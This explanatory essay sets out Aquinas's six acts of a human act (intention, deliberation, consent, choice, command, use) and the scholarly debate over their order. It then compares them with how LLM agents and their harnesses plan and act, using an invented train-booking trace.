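# Aquinas's stages of a human act and the planning of AI agents

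## The six acts in Aquinas's account

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) was a Dominican friar and theologian whose largest work, the *Summa Theologiae*, contains a detailed account of how a person acts for a purpose. He finds six acts between wanting something and getting it. The person intends an end, deliberates about how to reach it, consents to the suitable ways, chooses one of them, commands that it be done, and uses his or her powers to carry it out. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a given goal over many steps by using software tools, now do something that looks similar when they take a goal, search for a plan, select a tool and run it. How similar the two processes are depends on what Aquinas meant by each act, and several of his words, especially "consent", "command" and "use", have a narrower meaning than they do in ordinary English.

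The account takes up questions 8 to 17 of the First Part of the Second Part of the *Summa*, abbreviated I-II. Each question has several articles. An article opens with objections to Aquinas's answer, then gives the answer, then replies to each objection. So "q. 15 a. 3 ad 3" means the reply to the third objection in the third article of question 15. Some of the most useful material is in these replies. Aquinas takes much of his theory of choice from Aristotle, whom he calls "the Philosopher". John of Damascus, an eighth-century theologian, is his source for a good part of the sequence: judgment, approval, choice, an impulse to act, and use.

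In an invented example, a woman must be in Rome by noon on Friday for a friend's wedding and must spend less than €300 on the trip. A direct flight costs €340, a flight with one stop €210, and the night train €160. She takes the train.

### Human acts and other doings

For Aquinas, a human act proceeds from reason and will, unlike something that merely happens in a person or through one. *Treatise on Action*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, explains how he sorts movements in question 6 by where they start and what the mover knows. If porters carried the woman onto the train against her will, Aquinas would call the movement violent, because it would come from outside her and she would have no inclination towards it. Her digestion during the night comes from inside her but involves no awareness of any end. A dog that bolts down the platform after a dropped sandwich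 moves itself towards something it perceives and wants, but on Aquinas's view it does not grasp the sandwich as an end or fit means to it. Of these examples, only the woman's boarding the train to get to the wedding is a human act in the full sense. She knows that getting there is the point of what she is doing, and she could have weighed other ways of travelling, turned them all down, or stayed at home.

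If she takes the train only because flying terrifies her, her act is still voluntary, since she directly wills the train in order to avoid what she fears. If panic takes away her use of reason altogether, there is no act of reason and so no act of will, although she may be to blame for having got into that state. Not booking anything can also count, in a broad sense, as a voluntary human act that she is responsible for, whether she decides against going or never decides.

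Aquinas distinguishes elicited acts, which the will itself produces, from commanded acts, which another power carries out under command. Walking and speaking are commanded acts, and so is much thinking. Force can interfere only with commanded acts. Other people can move a person's body, but they cannot coerce her will, because an act of will is by definition an inclination that comes from within and follows from something she knows.

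### How reason and will move each other

For Aquinas, reason takes things in and judges them. The will, which he calls a rational appetite, is the power of wanting what reason presents as good. The two seem to depend on each other. The woman cannot want the night train until she has thought of it, and she will not think about trains unless she wants to get somewhere.

In question 9, *Of That Which Moves The Will*, Aquinas answers that the will and the intellect move each other in different respects. The will moves the intellect to exercise its act, and the intellect moves the will by determining its object. Whether the woman spends this evening thinking about travel depends on her will. She then wants to take a train, and not something else, because of what her reason has presented to her will. Since neither power moves and is moved in the same respect, there is no vicious circle.

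If she thinks because she wants to, and wants because she has thought, the regress needs a starting point. In question 17, *The acts commanded by the will* in New Advent's edition, Aquinas locates it in the will, whose first act comes from nature or a higher cause rather than from reason's direction. The will wants happiness without having deliberated about it, and for Aquinas, God gave it this inclination. A reader who does not share the theology can still accept that some wanting has to be in place before any deliberating starts.

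The back-and-forth between reason and will makes it hard to assign each act to one power. Aquinas holds that the force of an earlier act persists in the act that follows it, so an act of the will can carry something of reason, and an act of reason can carry something of the will. His main example of the first is choice and of the second is command, and he gives each a two-part description. He also guards against treating the powers as separate agents within the person. Just as the eye sees for the whole body, the intellect understands and the will wills for all the powers, and it is the human being who has both that commands and chooses.

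### Ends, means and the order of the six

An end is what an act is for, and means are what someone does for the sake of it. In question 8, *Of The Will, In Regard To What It Wills*, Aquinas holds that to will something, strictly speaking, is to will an end. Means are good and wanted only in relation to the end, so in wanting them the will wants the end itself. The woman wants the night train only as a way to get to Rome.

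The same thing can also be an end in one stretch of action and a means in another. Question 13, *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, gives the example of a physician. Health is the end of medical work, so a physician, as a physician, does not choose whether to aim at it. But someone responsible for the patient's soul may treat health or sickness as a means to a further end. Likewise, being in Rome on Friday is the end of the woman's travel planning and a means to seeing her friend married. Only the last end, happiness, can never be a means, so nobody chooses it.

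Aquinas discusses the six acts in a different order from the one in which they occur. In the prologue to question 8 of the *Summa Theologiae*, he places the will's own acts before commanded acts in his discussion, and the will's acts about the end before those about the means. Questions 8 to 12 therefore cover simple willing, enjoyment and intention. The prologue to question 13 then lists three acts of the will about means, which are choosing, consenting and using, without explaining why choice comes first. Aquinas says that deliberation precedes choice, but he discusses it straight after choice, in question 14. Deliberation is not on the list because it belongs to reason. Command also belongs to reason, and Aquinas leaves it until question 17, where he begins discussing the commanded acts. He therefore discusses command after use, although it comes before use in the act.

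The order in which the acts occur comes from combining two passages. In the third article of question 15 (*Consent, which is an act of the will* in New Advent's edition), Aquinas lists the apprehension of the end, the desire of the end, deliberation about the means, and the desire of the means, and in the third reply he puts consent before choice. In the third article of question 17, he goes from reason's judgment to choice, then command, then use.

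| | Act | Power that performs it | Article | In the Rome case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention (*intentio*) | will | q. 12 a. 1 | to get to Rome by Friday noon for under €300 |
| 2 | Deliberation (*consilium*) | reason, at the will's prompting | q. 14 a. 1 | finds two flights and a train |
| 3 | Consent (*consensus*) | will | q. 15 a. 1 | approves the one-stop flight and the train |
| 4 | Choice (*electio*) | will, in the order reason gives | q. 13 a. 1 | prefers the train |
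| 5 | Command (*imperium*) | reason, by the will's power | q. 17 a. 1 | "Book it" |
| 6 | Use (*usus*) | will | q. 16 a. 1 | sets eyes, hands and legs to work |

English translators usually translate *consilium* as "counsel". Later followers of Aquinas extended the list by pairing acts of the will with acts of the intellect, much as the handbook chapter *Human Acts* does. The best-known version has twelve steps.

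### Intention

Simple willing comes before intention. The woman thinks of being at the wedding and wants it. In question 12 of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas uses the example of health to distinguish three ways the will can relate to an end. A person can simply want health, can rest in health already possessed, which is enjoyment, or can want health as something to be reached by way of something else, which is intention. *Treatise on Action* turns this into a test, on which someone intends a good if and only if he or she is inclined to deliberate about means to it. A cousin who would love to be at the wedding but never looks at a timetable only wishes to be there.

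One good objection in the first article is that intending involves ordering something to an end, and ordering is reason's work, so intention ought to belong to reason. Aquinas agrees that reason does the ordering. But he holds that intention is the tending to the end that follows this order, and that it belongs to the will because the will moves the other powers towards the end, much as an architect moves the builders towards what he intends.

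Aquinas makes three other points about intention that matter for the Rome case. The woman can intend to be in Rome without knowing how she will get there, and Aquinas takes this as a sign that intention and choice differ. She can intend it although it is not her last end; he compares a journey from A to C through B, where B is a stopping point but not the final one. She can also intend more than one thing at once, such as arriving on time and staying under €300. Reason can take several things together as one object of intention, and a person may prefer one thing to another because it serves more purposes.

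### Deliberation

Question 14 of Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* (Benziger English translation, 1947) defines deliberation as an inquiry by reason that comes before a judgment about what to choose. People need this inquiry because their actions concern particular things that could turn out otherwise and are therefore uncertain. For example, a train may run late, or a fare may change from one day to the next.

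Deliberation belongs to reason, but the will supplies both its subject matter and its motive. The woman deliberates about something she wants to do, and she does so because she wants to get to Rome. Deliberation adds possible ways of reaching the end, which intention alone does not contain.

Aquinas holds that deliberation never concerns the end, because an inquiry has to start from something it does not question, and in practical matters that is the end. If the woman begins to wonder whether to go to the wedding at all, then for the time being she no longer holds the wedding as her end. She is treating it as a possible means to a further end, such as keeping a friendship. Deliberation also takes for granted what the person perceives, such as that the screen shows €340, and what she already knows in general, such as that people need sleep. It works back from the end towards something she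 can do at once.

In the fourth article, Aquinas says that not every act needs deliberation. He exempts acts with a fixed method, such as forming letters when writing, and matters of little importance, such as which of two identical seats to take. Where the right course is obvious, a person judges at once. An act still requires this judgment even without deliberation, because choice depends on deliberation only for the judgment that concludes it.

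Aquinas traces the Latin word for deliberation to "sitting together". Particular cases have more circumstances than one person easily notices, so several people deliberate about them better. The woman might well call a friend who has taken the night train. A person can also deliberate about what someone else will do, if the other acts as their instrument, as a master deliberates about what he will do through a servant.

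By Monday evening she has found three means through her inquiry. The direct flight would get her to Rome on time but would break the limit she set. The other two satisfy everything she intends.

### Consent

Consent is the will's approval of what deliberation has found suitable, and it adds nothing else to deliberation. A person can see that something would work and feel no pull towards it. Aquinas quotes John of Damascus, who says that if someone judges "without affection" for the thing judged, there is no consent. The woman consents to the one-stop flight and the train because she would be content with either, but she does not consent to the direct flight.

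Aquinas assigns consent to the will partly because of the word's etymology. *Assentire*, to assent, means to feel towards something, which implies some distance from it and suits the intellect. *Consentire* means to feel with something, which implies a kind of union and suits the will, because the will tends to the thing itself. The etymology alone is not persuasive, but the third article gives a better argument, based on the order of the acts. Wanting the end comes before deliberation and starts it, so the will simply wills the end and does not consent to it. Wanting the means comes after deliberation and depends on its result. Consent is the will's movement applied to that result, and since deliberation deals only with means, so does consent.

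In the fourth article, Aquinas describes consent to an act as the final decision about what to do, which is hard to reconcile with a choice still to come. He seems to mean final in the way a highest court's decision is final. The final decision belongs to whoever judges everyone else, and within a person that is what he calls the higher reason, which judges human affairs by divine principles. Suppose the woman also thought of hiding in the train's lavatory to avoid paying the fare. Until it is settled whether she will resist this on principle, none of her judgments about it is final. Aquinas adds that the higher reason can consent just by failing to object, so if she simply goes along with the idea, she has consented to it. On this reading, consent settles whether a course of action is acceptable to her, but not which acceptable course she takes.

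### Choice

She now has two acceptable ways of getting to Rome and can take only one. The article *Consent, Moral* describes a further investigation at this point, in which the person asks which of the available means is best, and then the act of choice. Aquinas does not devote a separate question to this further investigation, but he insists that a comparison precedes choice and that choice does not consist in it. Choice adds preference to consent, since the will takes one means over another. The train costs €50 less than the flight and reaches Rome on time, so she takes it.

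In question 13, Aquinas says that choice is substantially an act of the will and formally an act of reason. He is answering the first objection, which assigns choice to reason because choosing involves comparing, and comparing is reason's work. His example is a brave deed done for the love of God. The deed is in substance an act of courage, but its form, which makes it the kind of act it is, comes from charity. Similarly, the will moves towards the train, and reason gives that movement its form by directing it to a further end.

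Aquinas places two further restrictions on what she can choose. First, she can choose only her own actions. Strictly, she chooses to take the train rather than choosing the train itself, just as a man who chooses someone for a bishopric chooses to name him. Second, she can choose only what she believes possible. If the night train has sold out, she can still choose to take it while she thinks she can, but once she knows better she can at most wish that she could. Aquinas also thinks that reason's comparison leaves her some freedom in choosing.

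The difference between consent and choice depends on how many means are found acceptable. An objector in question 15 argues that if we consent only to means, consent is no different from choice, since both are a desire for the means. The Rome case illustrates Aquinas's reply. The woman finds both the one-stop flight and the train acceptable, so she consents to both, but she chooses only one. Consent and choice are then distinct, because she has consented to something she did not choose.

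If the one-stop flight sells out before she looks, deliberation finds only the direct flight and the train, and only the train costs under €300. Once she approves of the train, she has nothing further to settle. Aquinas writes that in this case consent and choice do not differ in reality but *ratione tantum*, only in our way of looking at them. Her act is consent in so far as she approves of taking the train, and choice in so far as she prefers the train to the direct flight, which she did not approve of. The six acts are therefore six things we can distinguish in a human act, but they are not always six separate events, because deliberation drops out when the means are obvious and consent merges with choice when only one means will do.

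### Command

The woman has chosen the train but is still sitting at her kitchen table. An objector in the first article of question 17 observes that someone does not do a thing merely because they judge it ought to happen. Command sets the chosen action in motion. It is reason's directive "do this", addressed to whatever has to carry out the choice.

Aquinas assigns command (*imperium*) to reason because to command is to direct someone by declaring something, and declaring is an act of reason. But the will is the first mover among a person's powers, and reason can move the others only because of a prior act of will, which in this case is choice. That prior act makes a command more than a statement that something is the thing to do.

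A person can command someone else or herself. If the woman tells her brother to buy the ticket, her reason commands and his will carries it out. If she tells herself to buy it, the reason and the will are both hers. Commands can also fail. Augustine observed that the mind sometimes orders itself to will something and still does not will it. Aquinas attributes this to an imperfect command, in which opposite motives pull reason both ways. For example, the woman tells herself to settle for the train, then thinks of a proper bed in a hotel near the airport, and is still undecided an hour later.

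She cannot command everything in herself. She can tell herself to pay attention to the departure time, because reason can always be commanded to exercise its act. She cannot command herself to grasp a truth that she does not see, or to doubt a first principle. Her feelings are partly under her command. If she dreads tunnels, part of the dread depends on the state of her body, which reason does not control. Aquinas borrows a comparison from Aristotle's *Politics*, in which reason governs such feelings as a ruler governs free subjects, who can resist, and not as a master governs a slave.

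### Use, and what follows

"Use" is the most misleading of the six names. Here it means that the will applies a power, a limb or a thing to its activity. Riding is the use of a horse, and striking is the use of a stick, but Aquinas holds that we apply outside things to anything only through our own powers and limbs. The woman therefore uses her own powers and limbs first. Her will sets her eyes to reading the booking page, her fingers to typing, and later her legs to walking to the station, and through these she uses the phone and the train. Handling a tool counts as use because the will moves the hand, and a person who recites a poem in his head uses his memory in the same sense.

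In the act Aquinas calls use, the will is the first mover, reason directs, and the other powers execute, like instruments of a principal agent. Aquinas says we properly credit an action to the principal agent, as we credit the building of a house to the builder and not to his tools. He therefore calls use an act of the will, although its visible part takes place in the body.

Use is the carrying out of a command. A command may come days before anyone fulfils it, whereas using something goes together with the thing's own activity. A person does not use a stick before doing something with it. On Tuesday the woman can resolve to leave for the station at seven on Thursday evening, but the use that carries out this resolution begins when she gets up and walks. Aquinas also allows an earlier kind of use, before choice, in which the will uses reason to relate the means to the end. The sixth act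 in the list is the later kind, in which the will moves the powers that execute the command.

When someone reaches an end, as when the train gets in on Friday morning, the will can rest in it. Aquinas calls this rest enjoyment (*fruitio*) and discusses it in question 11, early in the book because it concerns the end. *Treatise on Action* notes that a person can also enjoy an end beforehand, by thinking of it as already possessed. Strictly, though, Aquinas reserves this rest only for the last end. The traveler wanted to reach Rome by noon in order to attend the wedding, and on Aquinas's view the wedding also serves a further end.

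## Steps in time or parts of one act

In the Rome case the six acts take most of a week. The woman compares fares on Monday evening and walks to the station on Thursday. The example makes Aquinas's list look like a timetable in which each act ends before the next begins, and some of his interpreters read it that way. Others read it as an analysis of one human act into parts, which we can tell apart as we can tell a statue's shape from its bronze. On this reading, several of the parts may happen at the same moment.

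The choice between the temporal and the analytic reading affects what we can learn from an AI agent's log. The log records, in time order, what the model wrote, which tools the surrounding software ran, and what results came back. It can show that the agent listed options before making a booking. Whether this order resembles Aquinas's account depends on whether his acts have to come one after another.

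### The twelve-step scheme

The temporal reading is clearest in the manuals, the textbooks that Catholic seminarians long used to study Aquinas. Writers usually trace the twelve-step scheme to two Dominicans, Charles-René Billuart in the eighteenth century and Ambroise Gardeil in the early twentieth. The scheme alternates acts of the intellect with acts of the will, from first thinking of the goal to enjoying it. Authors label the steps differently, especially step 11, but the usual form is as follows.

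| Steps | Intellect (at step 11, the powers that carry out the act) | Will | Nearest text in I-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | apprehension of the end | simple willing | q. 15 a. 3; q. 8 |
| 3–4 | judgment that the end is attainable | intention | none for step 3; q. 12 |
| 5–6 | deliberation | consent | q. 14; q. 15 |
| 7–8 | judgment of which means is best | choice | q. 13 |
| 9–10 | command | use | q. 17; q. 16 |
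| 11–12 | the powers' own activity ("passive use") | enjoyment | q. 16 a. 1 ad 2; q. 11 |

Most of this has some basis in the *Summa*. "Passive use", for example, develops a remark in New Advent's *Question 16. Use, which is an act of the will*, where Aquinas allows that John of Damascus was speaking of use as it belongs to the powers that carry out the act. Aquinas also describes will and reason alternating at one point, since he says that choice, an act of the will, precedes command and that use, another act of the will, follows it. The manuals extend this pattern to the whole act and have to supply some of the steps themselves.

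Step 3 has no article of its own, because Aquinas treats the question of whether an action is possible as part of deliberation. In New Advent's *Question 14. Counsel, which precedes choice*, he says we have to ask whether something would serve the end before we ask whether we can do it. The woman already intends to go to Rome when she looks at fares to find out whether she can get there for under €300.

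The judgment at step 7 matters more. Bowlin (1998), in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas*, supports it with a reply in question 13, writing that once the will has consented to several means, a judgment determines which is best. But elsewhere Aquinas identifies reason's judgment with the decision that ends deliberation. Consent is the will's response to that decision, so there the judgment comes before consent. The manuals therefore have to move the judgment or count two judgments. Aquinas Online's *The Nature of Voluntary Action*, a teaching page with a ten-act version of the scheme, lists "deliberation" as step 5 and "counsel" as step 7, although both words translate the same term in Aquinas, *consilium*.

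Farrell's *A Companion to the Summa* has the strictest alternation between intellect and will. It compares the acts to a football player's feet, left and right, with "never a break in the regularity of the succession". Farrell's example is a little girl with a coin to spend. She takes counsel and finds that toys and chocolates would both do, consents to both, judges in favour of the chocolates, chooses them, and buys them under the direction of command. But his account of the end breaks the pattern, because the will first wishes for the end and then wants it in earnest, with no act of the intellect named in between. He also grants that we can skip counsel and do the first thing that enters our minds. When everything runs smoothly, he says, the acts follow so fast that they are difficult to separate. That may be true, but if speed explains every missing step, the scheme cannot be checked against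 experience.

### Objections to the alternation

Kevin Flannery objects to the way the manuals pair deliberation with consent and judgment with choice. Wang (2008), in *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will*, quotes his complaint that the will then only propels what the intellect has already decided. Flannery's own order is deliberation, judgment, consent, choice, which leaves several options open when the person chooses. In Farrell's story, the girl has already settled on chocolates in her judgment before she chooses. John Finnis, whom Wang also quotes, argues that deliberation ending in a choice must have produced at least two judgments. The woman judges both the one-stop flight and the train worth taking, and her choice settles the matter. Both objections concern where judgment belongs and how many judgments there are, so someone could accept them and still think that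 the acts follow one another in time.

Westberg (1994), in *Right Practical Reason*, makes a larger change and reduces the act to intention, deliberation, decision and execution, with no separate phase for consent or command. According to Bowlin, Westberg wanted to end a long quarrel between intellectualists such as Alan Donagan, who hold that the intellect controls the will, and voluntarists, who think the will can move itself independently. Westberg blames the quarrel on the idea that reason and will operate in sequence, which implies that one or the other makes the real decision. He holds that both are at work in every phase. His main evidence is Aquinas's description of choice as an act of the will in its matter and an act of reason in its form. Since matter and form do not occur one after the other, Westberg concludes that the practical reasoning is the choice itself, with desire and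 judgment joined at each premise. Bowlin adds that Servais Pinckaers had already tried to favour neither power.

Westberg treats the acts of intellect and will within each phase as parts of one act, but his reading leaves room for the four phases to follow one another in time. Bowlin objects that Westberg merges simple willing with intention, which Aquinas needs to keep separate. A healthy person always finds health desirable but, on an ordinary day, intends nothing about it. Bowlin argues that Aquinas relies on this difference when he says that we want certain goods by nature but do not pursue them of necessity. Bowlin also thinks Westberg's reading will not persuade voluntarists, because if the intellect fixes what the will wants, it hardly matters to them whether the acts of intellect and will are simultaneous or successive.

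The most direct disagreement over succession is between David Gallagher and Lawrence Dewan, and it starts from a regress. Suppose the woman chooses the train because she has the price in mind and not the bad night's sleep. If she is free, she must have some control over which of these she attends to. That control looks like an earlier act of will, which would depend on something she had already considered, and so on backwards. In a 1994 article, Gallagher answers that the deciding consideration arises in the choice itself. He holds that the will "follows" reason because the choice gets its definite content from reason, not because it has to come later. He concludes that there is no series of acts and so no regress. He accepts that ordinary deliberation comes before choice, so his claim covers only the final consideration and the choice.

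Dewan (1999), in *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, replies that Aquinas explicitly describes a series. He points to a passage in question 14 where the will starts the inquiry because the person wants the end, and later tends towards the means that reason has put in order. Dewan finds the same structure in question 6 of *De malo*, a set of disputed questions from around 1270. There, someone wants to be healthy, deliberates about what would bring health, and ends by wanting to take the medicine. The will moves itself through deliberation from wanting the end to wanting the means. Dewan says Aquinas stops the regress with a first movement of the will that comes from outside the person, from God, a movement Gallagher leaves out of his solution.

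I think Dewan is right that a series exists, on the strength of these texts.

But a series of causes need not be a series in time. When the woman pulls her suitcase, her pulling causes it to move, and the two happen at the same time. Dewan's order is also open to question, because he places deliberation, judgment and command all before choice, whereas Aquinas says in question 17 that reason commands after the will has chosen.

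### What Aquinas's wording supports

Several passages seem to describe steps in time. In New Advent's *Question 15. Consent, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas sets out the "order of action" with "first" followed by several "thens". In New Advent's *Question 17. The acts commanded by the will*, he places choice "after" judgment, command "after" choice, and use "last of all".

But in the same article of question 17, Aquinas says that a command naturally precedes its fulfilment and sometimes precedes it in time as well. One thing naturally precedes another when the other depends on it, whichever exists earlier. In the next article, on how a command and the act it commands form one whole, he adds that one part of a whole can precede another, as the heart precedes the other parts of the body. His "thens" can therefore express dependence. The argument in question 15 supports this, because Aquinas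 explains the order of the acts by what each presupposes. McInerny (1991) relates them in the same way in *The structure of human action*.

In question 16, Aquinas explains why use comes after choice without mentioning time. The will can have what it wants imperfectly, by being ordered towards it, or perfectly, by having it in reality. Choice completes the will's ordering towards the means, and use begins the move towards having the thing in reality. He adds that every act of the will contains consent, choice and use, so that a person consents to choose and even consents to consent. These are hard to take as separate events, because if each choice needed an earlier consent, and each consent needed another before it, no one could ever choose.

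The analytic reading has its own trouble with deliberation. It implies that deliberation is a distinguishable part of every human act, as shape is of every statue. But Aquinas holds, in the fourth article of question 14, that acts such as forming letters need only a judgment and no inquiry.

In a reply in the same article, Aquinas says that even when only one means is available, a person may have to deliberate about how to use it. Deliberation is unnecessary only when both the means and the way of using it are fixed. So the woman may need to deliberate about which night train to take, even if only a train will get her there, but she doesn't deliberate about how to type her name on the booking form. Aquinas also holds that people deliberate in arts that involve conjecture, such as medicine and commerce.

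Deliberation also begins and ends in time. In *De malo*, Aquinas argues that something must move the will to deliberate because the will has not always been willing to do so, and in his example a patient wants the medicine once deliberation has ended. A command can come days before anyone carries it out. But consent and choice are one event when the agent approves only one means, and the will's use of a limb happens at the same time as the limb's movement.

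Neither reading fits all six acts. The texts support a fixed order of dependence, but some acts are separate episodes, some happen together, and deliberation is sometimes missing. The twelve-step scheme is a reasonable list of what a human act may include, but not every act goes through all twelve as separate steps.

### What an agent's log can show

Suppose two agents receive the woman's task. The first agent's log contains a list of two flights and a train, a comparison of their prices, and then a call to a tool that books the train. The second agent's log contains only the same booking call.

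If Aquinas's stages are strictly steps in time, the first log is evidence that the agent's process resembles his sequence, though it can't show that the steps were acts of reason and will. The second log is evidence against a resemblance, since at least one stage seems to be missing. If the stages are strictly parts of one act, they need not appear one after another. The order of the first log's entries is then little evidence of a resemblance, and the lack of a visible planning step in the second doesn't rule one out.

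On the mixed reading, what the missing plan means depends on the task. If the instructions had already named the train, the date and the class of seat, a person in the second agent's place would not have deliberated either. If the instructions gave only the wedding and the budget, the agent had something to inquire into, and the lack of a recorded inquiry is a real difference from what Aquinas describes, though not a conclusive one, because a model may compare options without writing the comparison down. In both cases Aquinas requires a judgment that the chosen course serves the end, and a bare tool call does not show that the agent made one.

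For the first agent, the order of the entries matters less than whether the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The model might have booked the train because of the price comparison, or it might have booked the same train whatever the list contained, and the two logs could look identical. One could test this by changing the train's price in the list to €400 and running the agent again from that point. If it still books the train, the comparison did not play the role Aquinas gives to deliberation. If it switches to the one-stop flight, the booking depends on the comparison, which is closer to what he means when he says that one act presupposes another.

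The order of the reasoning in a plan may not match the order of the actions either. Deliberation works back from the end, so the woman starts from noon on Friday, goes back to a train on Thursday evening, and arrives at buying a ticket on Monday. An agent's plan may instead list the steps in the order it will carry them out: buy the ticket, go to the station, board the train. A reader can't tell from that list alone whether the agent found these steps by working back from the wedding.

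## How an AI agent gets from a goal to an action

Two pieces of software together produce an agent's log. One is a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and continues a given text one small piece (a "token") at a time. The other is an ordinary program, usually called the harness, which sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and sends back the results. "Agent" here means the two together. Engineers use words such as "reasoning", "planner" and "memory" for parts of these systems, and this report uses them only as names.

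Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that most current agents start in response to an outside request, event or schedule, and can then take many steps without further instruction. In the Rome case, the woman types in her destination, deadline and spending limit and asks the agent to book whatever is best.

### What the model receives

The user's request is only a small part of the text that reaches the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes all of that text for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The text starts with a system message, followed by definitions of the available tools, instructions from the developers, notes on which folders the agent may change and where it is running, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role that sets how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages,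 user messages and the model's own earlier output.

An agent's system prompt contains the general instructions its developers write for it. A travel company might use one to require that the agent never book a non-refundable fare above €500. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, holds that the prompt makes an agent the particular agent it is, since developers can in principle swap the underlying model. A tool definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language, and the arguments the tool needs, such as two cities and a date for a train search.

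The model keeps no record of its own between calls. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that in the company's command-line agent, every call to the model includes the full history, with all earlier tool calls and results. This text has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

When a long task fills the context window, the harness "compacts" the history by replacing its older parts with a summary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its guide *How the agent loop works* that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive. If a summary kept the trip to Rome but lost the €300 limit, the model would no longer be doing the task the woman set, which is one way an agent can drift from its goal.

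### From text to an executed action

Many current models generate reasoning text before an answer or an action. This text may restate the task, list options or check a sum. A person reading the log cannot always see all of it. In Bolin's example, the log entry for the reasoning contains a short summary and an encrypted block, which the harness sends back to the model with the next request. How far the reasoning text reflects the computation that produces the action is disputed.

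After the reasoning, the model generates either a message to the user or one or more tool calls. A tool call is structured output that gives a tool's name, its arguments, and a label that lets the harness match the result to the call. At this point nothing has happened in the world, because a language model, in Weber's words, "cannot act; it can only produce text". Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the harness then reads the arguments, runs the operation (a database query, say, or a payment) and adds the output to the conversation as the result of that call. The model receives the tool's definition and the result, but never the tool's code. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead of the customer's program, but the model's part is the same.

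Developers can also put checks between the call and its execution, in case the model generates a call that goes beyond its instructions. In Anthropic's software, they can let some tools run automatically, block others, and require a person's approval for the rest. When a check blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and usually generates a different call or reports that it cannot continue. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that blocks the model from overwriting a file unless it has first called the tool that reads that file.

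### When the loop stops

The harness repeats this cycle until the model generates a response without a tool call. The harness treats that response as the end of the work and returns control to the user. The last message may be an answer or, as Bolin notes, a question.

The loop can also end early if it reaches a limit the developer set on rounds or spending, if the model refuses, or if the program crashes. Anthropic's software sets neither limit by default, so an agent with a vague task can run for a long time.

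The ordinary stopping rule does not test whether the agent has reached the goal. A developer can add such a test, and Anthropic provides a place for one at the end of the loop. Without a test, a model that generates "Your ticket is booked" ends the run normally even if no one has issued a ticket.

### The Rome task as a trace

The following trace is invented. It shows what an agent's log might contain after the woman's request, with the reasoning text in full.

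| Line | Produced by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | model, reasoning text | The trip must reach Rome by Friday noon and cost under €300. Flights and trains are both possible. |
| 2 | model, tool calls | Search flights; search trains |
| 3 | harness, results | Direct flight €340; one-stop flight €210; night train €160. All arrive before noon on Friday. |
| 4 | model, reasoning text | The direct flight is over the limit, so drop it. |
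| 5 | model, reasoning text | The one-stop flight costs €210 and the night train €160. Both arrive on time and the train is €50 cheaper. |
| 6 | model, tool call | Book the night train, one passenger, €160 |
| 7 | harness, result | Error: connection lost before payment, no ticket issued |
| 8 | model, tool call | Book the night train, one passenger, €160 |
| 9 | harness, result | Ticket issued, with a booking number |
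| 10 | model, message to the user | The night train is booked for €160 and arrives on Friday morning. |

The harness called the model four times, and the calls produced, in order, lines 1 and 2, lines 4 to 6, line 8, and line 10. Line 10 contains no tool call, so the loop ended there. If the developer had allowed only two rounds of tool use, the run would have stopped after the error in line 7, and the woman would have had no ticket.

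The error in line 7 did not crash the agent because the harness passed it to the model as an ordinary result. Fan and colleagues' harness does the same. An agent can get stuck repeating an action that keeps failing, so their harness also counts identical calls in a row and adds a reminder to the model's input once the count passes a set number. Repeating the call once, as in line 8, was harmless because the error showed that no ticket existed. If line 7 had contained only "connection lost", repeating the call might have bought a second ticket.

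The harness did not require lines 4 and 5. The three fares were already in the model's context after line 3, and the harness would have run the booking in line 6 if the model had generated it then.

### Interleaved reasoning and acting

The Rome trace follows the most common design, in which the model alternates between reasoning text and tool calls, and each result can change the next step. Engineers call it ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", after a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Weber compared 22 systems and found that the coding agents of four major providers all use this loop and can hand parts of the work to other agents. She worked alone and relied partly on the vendors' own descriptions, but the accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub describe the same basic cycle.

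In such a system, "search" can mean looking up information in a database, as in lines 2 and 3 of the trace, or plan search, which means generating and comparing possible courses of action before taking one. In the interleaved design, plan search happens only if the model does it while generating its output, as in lines 4 and 5, where it compares three ways of travelling. The harness runs the call it receives without asking for alternatives or scoring them. The loop can also use trial and error, trying another action when the first fails, which works well for a fare query but badly for a purchase.

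Some interleaved agents also keep a written plan. Codex has a built-in tool that lets the model record and update a list of steps. Fan and colleagues tested a similar tool on software tasks with four models, and their harness added the current plan to the model's input on every round. The weaker models succeeded more often with the plan, mainly because their runs lasted long enough to attempt a change to the code. The stronger models succeeded about as often with or without it, but the plan lowered the cost of their runs by cutting out repeated checks after the change. Because a model without the tool can still plan in its reasoning text, the experiment measures the effect of storing a plan, not of planning itself.

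### Planning first and executing afterwards

In the second design, a model writes the whole plan first, and other components then carry it out. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, describe a version they built at the software company SAP. A planner model selects relevant agents from a register of up to 200, using short summaries of what each can do. It then writes a graph in which each point is a task and each arrow shows that one task depends on another. Before starting, the system checks the graph's form, for example that no two tasks wait for each other.

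For Rome, the planner might write a graph with a flight search and a train search side by side, then a comparison of the results, then a booking. An executor would run both searches at once. After each result, a model outputs one of three verdicts: continue, retry with a changed message, or interrupt. The connection error in line 7 would probably lead to a retry. If the night train had sold out, the verdict might be to interrupt, and a replanner would revise the graph while keeping the finished work.

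This design puts planning in a separate stage, but that stage need not include a search over plans. In the SAP system, the planner writes one graph, and the checks test only whether that graph is well formed, not whether a different one would be better. In the Rome graph, comparing the flight and the train is a step in the plan because the planner does not have the fares when it writes the graph.

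*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, describes the interleaved loop as adaptable but short-sighted. It describes a plan made in advance as needing less compute but being brittle, because one failed early step can invalidate the rest. A common compromise is to plan in outline and run an interleaved loop inside each step.

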